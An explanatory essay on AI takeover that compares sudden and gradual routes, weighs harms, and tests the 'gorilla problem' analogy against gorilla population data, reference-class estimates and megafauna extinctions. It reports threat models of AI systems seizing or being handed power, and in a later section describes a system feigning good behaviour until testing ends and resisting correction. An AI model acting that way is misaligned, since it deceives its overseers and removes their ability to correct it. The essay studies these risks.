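# Gradual and Sudden AI Takeover, and the Precedent of Human Dominance over Other Species

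## What counts as a takeover, and what counts as harm

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems, rather than people, hold effectively all power over what happens in the world. Researchers have outlined several routes to it, including some in which AI systems seize power within days and others in which people hand it over one task at a time over decades. They disagree about whether the slow routes would be any less harmful to the people who live through them.

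In one version of 2060, a group of AI systems attacks in the spring, disables the world's armies and governments within a week, kills a great many people in the process, and runs the planet from then on. In another, there is no violence. From 2030 onwards, companies hire AI systems because the systems do better work for less money, ministries follow, and voters mostly approve. By 2060, no person makes any large decision or could reverse one.

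A teacher who survives a sudden takeover that lasts a week may have lost her family, while a teacher in a gradual takeover has lost nobody to violence, but neither has any say in what comes next. Little else follows from either kind of takeover. Both women might be well fed or destitute, and they might or might not be free to choose where they live. The AI systems might be doing something splendid or something pointless with the resources that people no longer control.

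### The terms

A misaligned AI system has aims that differ seriously from what its developers and users intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is pursuing the intended goal badly. A misaligned system competently pursues a goal that its developers and users did not intend, more like an employee who steals than one who gives a bad presentation.

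A misaligned AI system is not necessarily out of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might still control one with good enough safety measures. They borrow the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until these become too complex or opaque to supervise. The violent 2060 scenario is an active case, and the contractual one is passive.

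There is some laboratory evidence for active loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication on whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered enough of it, and would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is weak evidence about newer ones. The review does not cover passive loss of control.

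In the broad sense, "takeover" means that AI systems come to hold effectively all power, by whatever route. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. The paper also describes a world that AI has made so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it, and calls this disempowerment without calling it takeover. Only the violent 2060 scenario is a takeover in the narrow sense. The broad sense is better for comparing routes, because the narrow one excludes the slow route by definition.

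Disempowerment is the state in which people can no longer decide, alone or together, what happens to them. Much writing on AI uses the phrase "loss of control" for something close to this, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared existing definitions and found too little consensus to work with. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) usefully define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition focuses on people rather than machines, so people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Control also comes in levels. For example, a town may run its schools as it likes but have no influence on the economy that funds them.

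An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. One difficulty is whether it has to happen all at once. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as a "single decisive event" rather than an accumulation of bad ones. A strict reading of this would exclude the contractual 2060 scenario, however badly it ended. Kasirzadeh argues for a second type, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The definition above covers both types because it depends only on the outcome.

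The other difficulty is defining "could have been." *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys possible meanings, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value. Carlsmith, who leaves the question unresolved, shows how both can give the wrong answer. If potential means the best future still possible, then an AI regime that could build a wonderful world but never will has destroyed no potential. If a catastrophe is a loss of expected value, then learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would count as one.

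Carlsmith also distinguishes disempowerment from catastrophe, which matters more for comparing modes of takeover. His argument for AI risk has six premises. The fifth is that misaligned AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which needs its own defence because someone could accept the fifth premise and still argue that the systems would build a good future. Carlsmith doubts they would, because he sees no reason for intelligence to lead to good aims. A program built to lose at chess, for example, would not adopt winning as its goal just because it became more intelligent. In 2021, he estimated the chance that all six premises would come true by 2070 at about 5%. A year later, he put it at more than 10%.

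### Does AI power mean human powerlessness?

Bales's paper is largely about why AI systems could gain power without people losing it. Power over somebody is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not, while power to do things is the capacity to act in many ways and achieve many ends. Bales calls illegitimate power over others domination, which always has a victim. Not all power over others disempowers them, since a decent basketball coach has power over the team with the players' consent and for their good. Gaining power to do things also doesn't require a victim. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and leaves everyone else more capable as well.

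The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power as the capacity to do things. Money, computing hardware and energy help with nearly any goal, so systems with nearly any goal have reason to acquire them. It doesn't follow that humans would lose out unless there is also reason to think the systems would rule people or gain at their expense.

Bales considers why AI systems might want to rule people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. Ruling people would make sense only for systems in a middle range of capability. Less capable systems could not subdue anyone, and far more capable ones would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human resistance. If capabilities grow smoothly, AI will pass through this range at some point. But the range may be empty, if any system strong enough to rule people is already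 strong enough to ignore them.

Even inside the band, force may be a poor choice. People would retaliate using any AI systems they still controlled, and if many AI systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. Nations often do better by trading for a neighbour's products than by conquering the neighbour, and the same might be true for AI systems. Bales adds that trade can also be a way to wield power, though the argument then needs more steps.

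The danger from AI systems' growing capabilities is simpler. Systems with no goal of governing anyone may still take land, minerals and energy that people need, so the middle band does not matter here. How much they take depends on the scope of their goals. A system that must give one piece of stock advice in the next minute needs little, but one that must make as much money as possible, by any means and with no end date, can always use more. Bales grants in a footnote that a great many systems with modest goals could together strip the world of resources, but leaves that case for a separate paper. This omission matters here because accounts of slow takeover mostly involve many systems with limited jobs.

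Takeovers also vary in what people would lose. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Incapacitation means that people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships and build decent daily lives. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation, which can happen without anyone being incapacitated. In his most striking case, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no voice.

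He concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems turn out far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, but he considers the arguments that they will turn out this way speculative and the matter unsettled. He also sets extinction aside, whereas Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives it as an example of permanent disempowerment. Extinction does leave people without power, but the term then covers both mass killing and a loss of influence in which nobody dies, which is a good reason to count deaths separately.

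### Speed, numbers and force

In practice, "gradual" and "sudden" each imply more than speed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts risks along several dimensions, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. In the familiar sudden story, one system takes power deliberately and by force. These accounts combine at least three separate features: how fast power passes, how many AI systems receive it, and whether they take it by force or people consent.

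The researcher Matthew Barnett's main distinction is between violent and peaceful disempowerment. A violent takeover can be slow, and a peaceful one can be fast. Rome conquered the Iberian peninsula by force, and it took about two centuries of fighting. East Germany's elected parliament voted in August 1990 to join the Federal Republic, and the East German state ceased to exist about six weeks later. A legislature could put its budget, courts and armed forces under AI management just as quickly and lawfully.

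Consent is harder to judge in the slow case, however. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may be the right path for humanity, provided that people choose it deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing. In the contractual 2060, customers agreed to their individual contracts but not to the combined result. That is less consent than Carlsmith asks for, though more than the victims of an invasion give. The process that Jan Kulveit and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment follows the same pattern.

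A takeover could involve one AI system or many. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world. The number of systems doesn't determine how fast a takeover happens. Many systems could take over quickly if a dozen companies reached the same breakthrough within months and their systems divided power among themselves, and a single system could take twenty years to outgrow its rivals.

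The speed of a takeover can refer to how fast AI capability grows, how fast power changes hands, or how fast damage occurs. On capability, Carlsmith distinguishes a rapid rise from one that breaks with past trends, and both from one that leaves a single actor far ahead. Power may shift at a different speed, since capabilities could leap in a month while the contracts that transfer power take thirty years to catch up. The pace of damage can also vary, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where decades of erosion end in an abrupt collapse.

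### Four measures of harm

The simplest measure of harm is how many people now alive would die earlier than they otherwise would have. This count should include people whom no system set out to kill. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a scenario in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. Deaths from hunger in that scenario should count just as deaths from a weapon would.

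Another measure is the welfare of the survivors, meaning their health, comfort, company and freedom from pain. Losing control over their own future is a further harm, even if they are treated well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists it as a harm in itself, alongside loss of money and loss of life. The last measure is long-run value, which covers everyone who might have lived later and everything they might have done. It is the hardest to assess, partly because AI systems might also have lives that go well or badly, and Carlsmith thinks researchers have very little idea how to tell.

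One takeover can be worse than another on some of these measures and better on others. Suppose that the week of violence killed 200 million people. The AI systems have since kept the survivors healthy and comfortable, but decide where they live and how many children they have. The systems have also begun to fill the galaxy with flourishing minds. Suppose that the thirty years of contracts killed nobody. People ended up poor because AI systems bought most of the land and energy, but people still run their own households and towns. The systems are filling the galaxy with industry that benefits no one.

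| Measure | Seized in a week | Handed over in thirty years | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 million | none | the week |
| Welfare of survivors | comfortable | poor | the thirty years |
| Control over their own future | none, even in private life | local only | the week |
| Long-run value | much of it survives | nearly all lost | the thirty years |

These details are invented, and swapping them between the columns would create no contradiction, so speed and force don't determine them. Whether speed and force make some of the details more likely is an empirical question.

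Permanence can also change which of two takeovers is worse. Suppose AI systems kill a billion people in a war and rule for forty years, until the survivors switch them off and rebuild. In Bales's galaxy, nobody dies, but humanity is confined to one planet forever. The war is worse by a billion deaths, but it might do little damage to the long-run future. In Bales's case humanity loses everything beyond the Earth, which is a greater long-run loss unless the AI civilisation there is worth having.

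No AI system has held this kind of power, so there are no past AI takeovers to assess by these measures. The closest precedent is human power over other species, which is why animals often come up in the debate, most often in the argument that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. It still provides real cases in which a more capable kind of agent gained control over others, sometimes within decades and sometimes over millennia, with or without intent to harm.

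## Gorillas and the argument from human dominance

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the Oxford Martin School, attributed this to human brains, since people have no advantage in strength or claws. He suggested that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

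Russell named the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces. He writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are.

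The two versions share an argument:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. As a result, what happens to gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas.
3. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than people.
4. Those machines would dominate people for the same reason that people dominate gorillas.
5. What happens to humanity would then depend more on the machines than on people.

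The conclusion is that humanity's fate would depend on the machines, which is close to what disempowerment means here. Oxford University Press, Bostrom's publisher, describes even humanity's survival as depending on the superintelligence's goals, which could be good or bad. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires another premise, about what the machines would want or what they would do to people while pursuing something else.

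The argument also doesn't show how quickly machines would overtake people. The gorilla and human lineages separated millions of years ago, but the logging roads and mining camps that now threaten gorillas are recent. The argument's five steps are equally sound, or unsound, whether machines overtake people in a century or an afternoon, and whether there is one machine or a million.

### What has happened to the gorillas

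There are two species of gorilla, each with two subspecies, and they have fared quite differently.

| Subspecies | Number | Trend | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | 361,900 in 2013 | falling by about 2.7% a year | hunting for meat, Ebola |
| Grauer's | fewer than 7,000 | down about 60% in some 20 years | war, hunting, mining, forest loss |
| Mountain | 1,063 in the last full counts | rising | human diseases, snares, unrest |
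| Cross River | 200 to 300 | far below its level three centuries ago | hunting, snares, forest clearance |

Western lowland gorillas make up about 99% of the total. The 2013 estimate of 361,900 appears in IUCN A.P.E.S. Wiki's *Western Lowland Gorilla*, part of a great ape database run by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Inverse gives an IUCN figure of 316,000 for 2018. This is probably a projection rather than a new count, because a decline of 2.7% a year from 361,900 would give almost exactly that number after five years. At that rate the population halves about every 25 years. Gabon's gorillas declined faster, falling by half between 1983 and 2000, according to the assessment by Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues (2018) for the IUCN's Red List of threatened species.

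Grauer's gorillas live only in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, a 2016 study based on records from rangers and local communities, estimated that their population fell from 16,900 before the civil war to 3,800 afterwards, a drop of 77% in one generation. A newer IUCN assessment, summarised in Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), puts the population at just under 7,000, after a decline of roughly 60% over about 20 years. The higher number comes from updated surveys and doesn't mean that the subspecies has recovered.

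WWF's *Cross River gorilla* estimates that 200 to 300 Cross River gorillas remain on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon. Robbins, in *Conservation Status of Gorillas and Their Habitats*, counted about 300 in 14 separate groups, and writes that human activity, rather than the gorillas' habitat needs, determines where they live. *Historical sampling reveals dramatic demographic changes in western gorilla populations*, a genetic study, dates the start of their decline to roughly three centuries ago, with wide margins of error.

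Mountain gorillas are the exception, because their numbers have grown. The Virunga volcanoes had 242 in 1981, about 480 in 2010 and 604 at the next census, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). The other population, around Bwindi in Uganda, grew from 400 in 2011 to at least 459 in 2018. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* adds this to the Virunga count for a total of 1,063. A new count at Bwindi began in May 2025, according to IGCP's *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched* (2025). A Ugandan official said in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) that preliminary data showed further growth, but no new total is out yet.

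These counts are not perfect. The Conversation's *We don’t know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* pointed out that the authorities had published the Bwindi result before other scientists reviewed it. The upward trend in the Virungas is hard to doubt, however, because 418 of the 604 gorillas there belonged to groups used to people, which rangers can follow daily and count easily.

### Harm without a plan

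People have reduced the number of western lowland gorillas without setting out to. Logging companies cut roads into the forest for timber, and poachers use them to bring guns in and carry meat out, often on the logging vehicles. Hunters shoot some gorillas deliberately, and others die in snares set for antelope. According to the IUCN A.P.E.S. Wiki, people don't rely on gorilla meat for food. Villagers mostly eat the small antelope they catch and sell larger animals to city markets. A gorilla's death therefore brings somebody a modest profit, and that person could usually have earned money or eaten without it.

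The other declines followed a similar pattern. During the Congolese war, armed groups in mining camps lived on bushmeat, including gorillas. The IUCN A.P.E.S. Wiki's *Cross River Gorilla* reports that in Cross River forests, snares set for other species injure and kill gorillas, and farmers have cleared forest for crops and livestock. People often killed individual gorillas intentionally, but the fall in numbers was mostly a by-product of many people pursuing timber, minerals, meat and land.

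Killing or capturing a western lowland gorilla is illegal in every country where the subspecies lives, but enforcement is often poor, and 59% of the population lives in areas without guards. So human behaviour determines what happens to the gorillas, but the outcome is not the one most humans want. This complicates the idea that humanity's future would depend on a superintelligence's goals. If many AI systems held power, the outcome could be bad for people even if most of the systems were well disposed towards them. This could happen if nobody stopped the few that were not, or if each system did a little damage while doing something else.

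The contrast between mountain and Grauer's gorillas is good evidence that gorillas depend on people. They belong to the same species and live in neighbouring forests, so a difference in their own abilities is unlikely to explain why one population has grown while the other has collapsed. The more obvious difference is how people have affected them. Mountain gorillas have had decades of guarded parks, cooperation across borders, and vets who remove snares and treat respiratory infections. Communities near the Ugandan parks receive a share of what tourists pay to see the gorillas, which gives them a reason to keep the animals alive. Grauer's gorillas, by contrast, were caught in a war. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because mountain gorillas are also easier to guard, being few and living in two small areas.

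Mountain gorillas still depend on protection, and the IUCN assessment concluded that they could quickly lose their recent gains if it ended. The assessment also scored each subspecies on how close it is to full recovery across its historical range. Mountain gorillas scored only 25%, and Grauer's gorillas 15%. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) reported from Bwindi that the mountain gorillas' forest is not expanding as their population grows.

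One young female's life shows how much a gorilla can depend on people. Los Angeles Times' *Reintroduced Grauer’s gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026) describes Lulingu, whom Congolese wildlife officials and a veterinary charity rescued from traffickers in 2016, when she was 18 months old. She grew up in a sanctuary until her keepers judged her ready to return to the forest, where she has now given birth. Her baby's survival may depend on a rebel group, the March 23 Movement, which has held much of the surrounding park since early 2025. Its control has led to more poaching and trafficking.

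Human control has limits, though. Ebola has killed huge numbers of western gorillas in some of the most remote parts of their range, and scientists don't fully understand how it spreads. By one calculation, a population would need 75 to 131 years to recover from an outbreak, even without poaching. People might eventually vaccinate wild gorillas, but for now the gorillas face a danger that humans didn't choose and don't know how to remove. This is compatible with the claim that the gorillas' fate depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, but it is a slight overstatement to say that their fate is in human hands.

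### Is intelligence what gives humans power?

Being more intelligent than another species is evidently not enough to control what happens to it. Carlsmith points to chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Gorillas likewise have no power over the less intelligent animals around them, except those within reach.

A natural reply is that humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't. Humans can talk, teach, plan years ahead and build on what earlier generations learned. Bostrom describes the human advantage in general intelligence as modest and thinks it compounded over time. On the threshold view, chimpanzees and mice are both below the threshold, so the gap between them doesn't matter much.

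The threshold reply seems right about humans, but someone still has to show that machines would cross a comparable threshold relative to people, and the example of gorillas doesn't help with that. Carlsmith handles this by definition, since the systems that worry him outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. Such a system's relation to people would clearly not be like a chimpanzee's relation to a mouse. But if it can do all of those things better than anyone, that is already a reason to worry, and the comparison with gorillas adds little beyond a vivid illustration.

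The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a more basic objection, that intelligence has too many dimensions for one mind to be called smarter than another. Russell answers him in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's standard, then, humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still control what happens to them. Russell is right that a species can lose its independence without being worse at everything. But his example also suggests that dominance depends on particular abilities rather than on overall intelligence, and a machine could be far ahead of people in many respects while lacking one of those abilities.

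Carlsmith also doubts that intelligence, even combined with accumulated culture and technology, best explains human control. He notes that a single human with no education or equipment would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors are groups, such as countries and companies, that use tools and knowledge no member could reproduce alone.

The timing of the gorillas' decline supports him. People with modern brains have lived in Africa for well over 100,000 years, but the declines described above took place within the last few centuries, and the steepest within the last few decades. Human brains did not improve much in that time, but the population grew and people gained things such as firearms, roads, and city markets for meat. If individual intelligence were the main cause, these losses should have come much earlier.

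AI systems could still be dangerous. Carlsmith answers his own doubt by arguing that non-human agents could also form groups and use technology, perhaps more effectively than people do. Developers can copy a program far more easily than anyone can raise and educate a child, and programs can share information much faster than people can talk. They could also start from existing human science and industry instead of rebuilding them. A better version of the opening premise would therefore be that humans dominate through some mix of intelligence, numbers, culture and technology. Machines might come to have more of all four than humans do.

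The amended premise is more plausible. Under it, a brilliant system running on one computer, with no money, copies or machinery, might resemble a lone human in the forest. It would first need to acquire these things, and people could stop it or hand them over because the system was useful. It is hard to say how long that would take. Copying software takes minutes, but building factories and winning contracts takes longer.

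### People build AI systems, but gorillas did not build people

Carlsmith thinks another difference matters more than either of these doubts. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI systems. Bostrom similarly writes that "we get to make the first move". AI developers can at least try to choose a system's goals, test a group of systems and keep only the harmless ones. They can also study how a system works before anyone relies on it. The ancestors of gorillas could do none of this with early humans. People may also be able to trade with AI systems, which gorillas could never do with humans.

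Carlsmith warns in a footnote that this control may not be enough to produce the outcomes people want, and he finds the analogy between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Developers similarly shape their systems largely by rewarding results. A system could achieve those results because it had the intended aim, or because it had another aim that happened to lead to the same behaviour in training.

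Russell is just as doubtful about present methods. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that nobody had offered even a plausible account of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent entities forever. But he also proposed that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build them to take into account their own uncertainty about what people want. Such a machine would have reason to ask permission before doing anything drastic and to let people switch it off, since they might know it was about to do harm. Russell wasn't sure that this was the final solution. Still, the proposal depends entirely on the difference between people and gorillas, and it would make little sense coming from someone who thought people were bound to share the gorillas' fate.

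Testing is difficult because a power-seeking AI system might try to avoid being corrected. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination may be hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the cleaning. If an AI system understood that a test would decide whether people deployed it, it would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. Passing would then be weak evidence of good aims, and even weaker evidence for more capable systems. Uuk and colleagues reviewed laboratory studies of this kind of strategic deception, but found the evidence weak overall.

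People can design AI systems, which gives them a real chance to avoid the gorillas' position, but they also have a motive to hurry that the gorillas' ancestors lacked. Companies and governments stand to gain from deploying AI systems before their rivals do, and Carlsmith's argument relies on these incentives being strong enough to make even a dangerous system attractive.

On balance, the best reason to doubt that humans will end up in the gorillas' position is that humans design AI systems, whereas gorillas did not design humans. This difference is much less reassuring about what would follow a takeover by misaligned systems, because the designers would already have failed to align them.

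### Turning the comparison into a number

The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) writes that an intelligence that could marginalise humanity is as plausible as human evolution itself. Campanella treats humans as an existence proof, which shows that one species can come to dominate the others but not how often this happens.

Zach Freitas-Groff, also an economist, tried to estimate that frequency in 2023. His *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* deals with superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to a future one that their frequency can serve as a starting estimate. His most important reference class is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than existing ones. He argues that if intelligent agents tend to seize resources, as theories of AI risk hold, then intelligent animals should show some sign of this tendency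 too.

About half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) disappeared after humans reached them, which could be taken as a 50% starting chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Freitas-Groff thinks this figure shouldn't be used alone, because humans are only one of the intelligent species that have appeared. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and as far as he knows the other seven have driven nothing extinct. So he also divides the 50% by eight, which gives 6.25%. Using all primates instead, of which he counts 450 species, gives 0.11%.

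He repeats the calculation for other measures of loss. When he counts genera rather than species, he divides by the four genera of great apes or the 72 genera of primates.

| Animals lost | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.08% |
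| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.04% |

The choice of animals changes the answer by a factor of about four in the "humans only" column. The choice of divisor changes it by a factor of up to 450, without any new information about extinctions. Even a small change in classification affects the answer. Biologists recognised the eighth great ape species, the Tapanuli orangutan, in 2017, and a year earlier the same method would have given 7.1% instead of 6.25%.

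Dividing by the number of great ape species builds Carlsmith's objection into the calculation, and Freitas-Groff cites the passage about chimpanzees and mice in a footnote. The chimpanzee counts as an intelligent species that caused no extinctions, and each such species lowers the average. One great ape species was involved in the loss of half the megafauna, and the other seven caused no losses. The 6.25% average therefore combines the chance that a new intelligence is like humans, rather than the other great apes, with the damage that a human-like intelligence does.

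The best divisor depends on what AI systems would be like. Someone who expects them to do science, build industries and pass on knowledge should group them with humans and divide by one. Someone who expects them to have a narrower intelligence might include the other apes. Including all 450 primate species is harder to justify, since they include lemurs and marmosets, and Freitas-Groff expects some primates to be much less intelligent than others. He reasons that intelligent animals outside the group, such as marine mammals, roughly offset them in the count.

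The estimate also depends on an assumption about speed. Humans took tens of thousands of years to have these effects, so if AI worked at the same pace, it would cause almost none of them within 50 years. If its pace depended on the amount of computation, 50 years might be enough for all of them. Freitas-Groff gives the two assumptions equal weight when estimating the share of resources that AI would control, which halves his long-run average of 12% to 5.99%.

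That 5.99% is his 50-year mean for control based on the species class, and the corresponding mean for extinction is 6.69%. Both include the divided and undivided figures, and the extinction mean also includes some figures for invasive mammals. Both averages depend on the method of averaging. A geometric mean, which gives small estimates more influence, reduces the extinction figure to 0.52%. A later passage in the document gives the ordinary mean for extinction over the same period as 8.24%, which conflicts with the 6.69%. Freitas-Groff calls the work "a rough, non-academic exercise", and the numbers are best treated as rough estimates.

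Across all his reference classes, the starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For AI control of resources now in human hands, they range from 5% to 60%. Control looks much more likely than extinction. His 50-year means show that this difference comes from classes other than the species class, which gives nearly equal figures for the two outcomes.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources, or transformation |
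|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Governments and companies | not estimated | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.94% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.29% | not estimated |

Governments and companies raise the estimate for control because they hold a large share of the world's wealth, and they have not wiped out the people who make them up. Inventions have often transformed society, but none has caused human extinction. Asteroids and similar threats greatly lower the extinction estimate and have no counterpart among the cases used to estimate control. Control should also be more common because extinction requires everyone to die, whereas an AI system can control some resources while nearly everyone stays alive.

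The two columns measure different things, however. The extinction column is meant as a probability, while most of the control column is a share, so 20% means a fifth of the world's resources, not a one-in-five chance that AI takes everything. AI control of a fifth of all resources would not count as a takeover here, because people would still control the rest. For the earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff uses the chance that an invention transforms society as a stand-in for control. His figures support the view that AI could gain considerable control without killing everyone, but they don't show that a complete takeover is several times more likely than extinction.

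Reference classes are also open to the objection that each side can pick the one that suits it. Freitas-Groff partly accepts this, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that it is useful to see which ones lead to alarm. He finds that people who rely more on what humans did to animals should worry more about AI.

The divisor matters less when comparing one takeover with another, because it mostly reflects uncertainty about whether a new intelligence will come to dominate at all. If misaligned AI systems already hold effectively all power, the seven harmless great apes are no longer relevant, and the better guide is the undivided human record, in which half of the megafauna species went extinct. That record is still a poor guide to the odds for people, who are far more numerous than any large animal was and live almost everywhere. It also doesn't distinguish quick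 losses from slow ones, since it combines extinctions over about 36,000 years. And because it leaves out harm short of extinction, it would show no harm to gorillas, even though the number of Grauer's gorillas has fallen by more than half in about 20 years.

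## Slow and fast losses among animals

Diprotodon, the largest known marsupial, went extinct in Australia tens of thousands of years ago, perhaps so gradually that no hunter could have noticed. American hunters killed nearly all of North America's bison in under 20 years, and traders and members of Congress knew about it at the time. The bison survived, and their numbers later grew. The two cases are a limited test of whether a slow loss is any safer than a fast one.

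### How a few kills could end a species

Diprotodon was a relative of the wombat. It weighed two tonnes, stood two metres high and had legs like pillars, according to The Independent. Archaeologists have found little sign that early Aboriginal people specialised in hunting big game, so hunting once seemed unlikely to have wiped out Diprotodon.

Brook and Johnson (2006), in *Selective hunting of juveniles as a cause of the imperceptible overkill*, modeled the effect of hunting young Diprotodon, which were smaller than adults and presumably easier to kill. They found that one or two such kills a year for every ten people would have been enough to cause extinction within centuries.

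Such a small number of kills could matter because Diprotodon bred slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a herd of 10,000 is stable because 1,000 young reach adulthood each year and 1,000 adults die. If 1,000 people living nearby kill one young animal a year for every ten people, they kill 100 a year. Only 900 young then replace the 1,000 adults that die, so the herd shrinks by 1% that year.

If hunters find fewer animals as a herd of 10,000 shrinks, the loss might stay at 1% a year. The herd would then lose a third of its animals in 40 years and be gone in about 920. If the hunters instead killed 100 a year however few remained, half the herd would be gone after 50 years and all of it after 100.

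Real populations can partly make up for such losses, because the remaining animals have more food and may raise more young. Brook and Johnson's conclusion held when they allowed for this and for hunters becoming less efficient as the animals grew scarce.

They call the process "all but imperceptible" on the scale of a human lifetime. In the invented example, someone who hunted from the age of 15 to 55 would see the herd fall from 10,000 to about 6,700. That is a large loss, but a single dry year might change the herd more than a year of hunting did. The hunter's grandchildren would grow up thinking the smaller herd was normal. The same extinction would look instantaneous to a geologist, because dating methods can't separate events that happened so long ago and only a few centuries apart.

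In this account, Diprotodon went extinct because many small groups were getting food in an ordinary way, even if none of them wanted it gone or hunted it very often.

### The case against a blitzkrieg

The older "blitzkrieg" theory holds that people entering a new land found large animals that didn't fear them, hunted them in preference to smaller ones, and quickly wiped them out. *Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary ‘megafauna’ extinctions* (Johnson, 2002) tested this by comparing extinct mammals with survivors in Australia, northern Eurasia, the Americas and Madagascar. If hunters had picked out large animals, large species should have been at greater risk than smaller species that bred just as slowly.

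Johnson studied nine groups of mammals in which some species had died out and others had survived. Within each group, larger species were more likely to have died out, but the size at which extinction became likely varied widely between groups. Half or more of the species were lost above 8 kg among lemurs, 32 kg among kangaroos, and 386 kg among cattle, goats and antelope. But the breeding rate at which extinction became likely was nearly the same across groups. The risk passed 50% when females had fewer than about one offspring a year, whatever the size of the animal.

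This is good evidence against blitzkrieg, at least as a general explanation. It fits light hunting much better, and Johnson saw no reason to think that light hunting would have wiped species out quickly. Diprotodon isn't in the comparison, because its whole group died out, leaving no survivors to compare it with, but Johnson considered it almost certain that such animals bred very slowly.

He also looked at 29 surviving slow-breeding species. About three quarters live in forests, mountains or other places where people would have had trouble seeing them, compared with 42% of the extinct species whose habitat he could establish. Many of the survivors live in trees. This suggests that contact with people was dangerous. It also counts against the idea that people did the damage mainly by burning the landscape, since fire should have harmed forest animals most.

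*Explaining the Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions* (Brook and Bowman, 2002) showed, however, that the results of models of extinction by hunting depend heavily on how little the prey fear human hunters. A model that assumes the animals never learn this fear can produce an extinction that wouldn't happen if they did. The paper concluded that the evidence from Australia did not prove blitzkrieg, or rapid extinction by hunting.

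Barry Brook worked on both this warning and the later Diprotodon model, which requires far fewer kills than blitzkrieg. That makes naivety less important, though animals that quickly learned to keep their young away from people might have escaped even light hunting. Johnson also doubted that naivety mattered much, because slow-breeding species in northern Eurasia had lived alongside human hunters for a very long time, yet did at least as badly as those in Australia.

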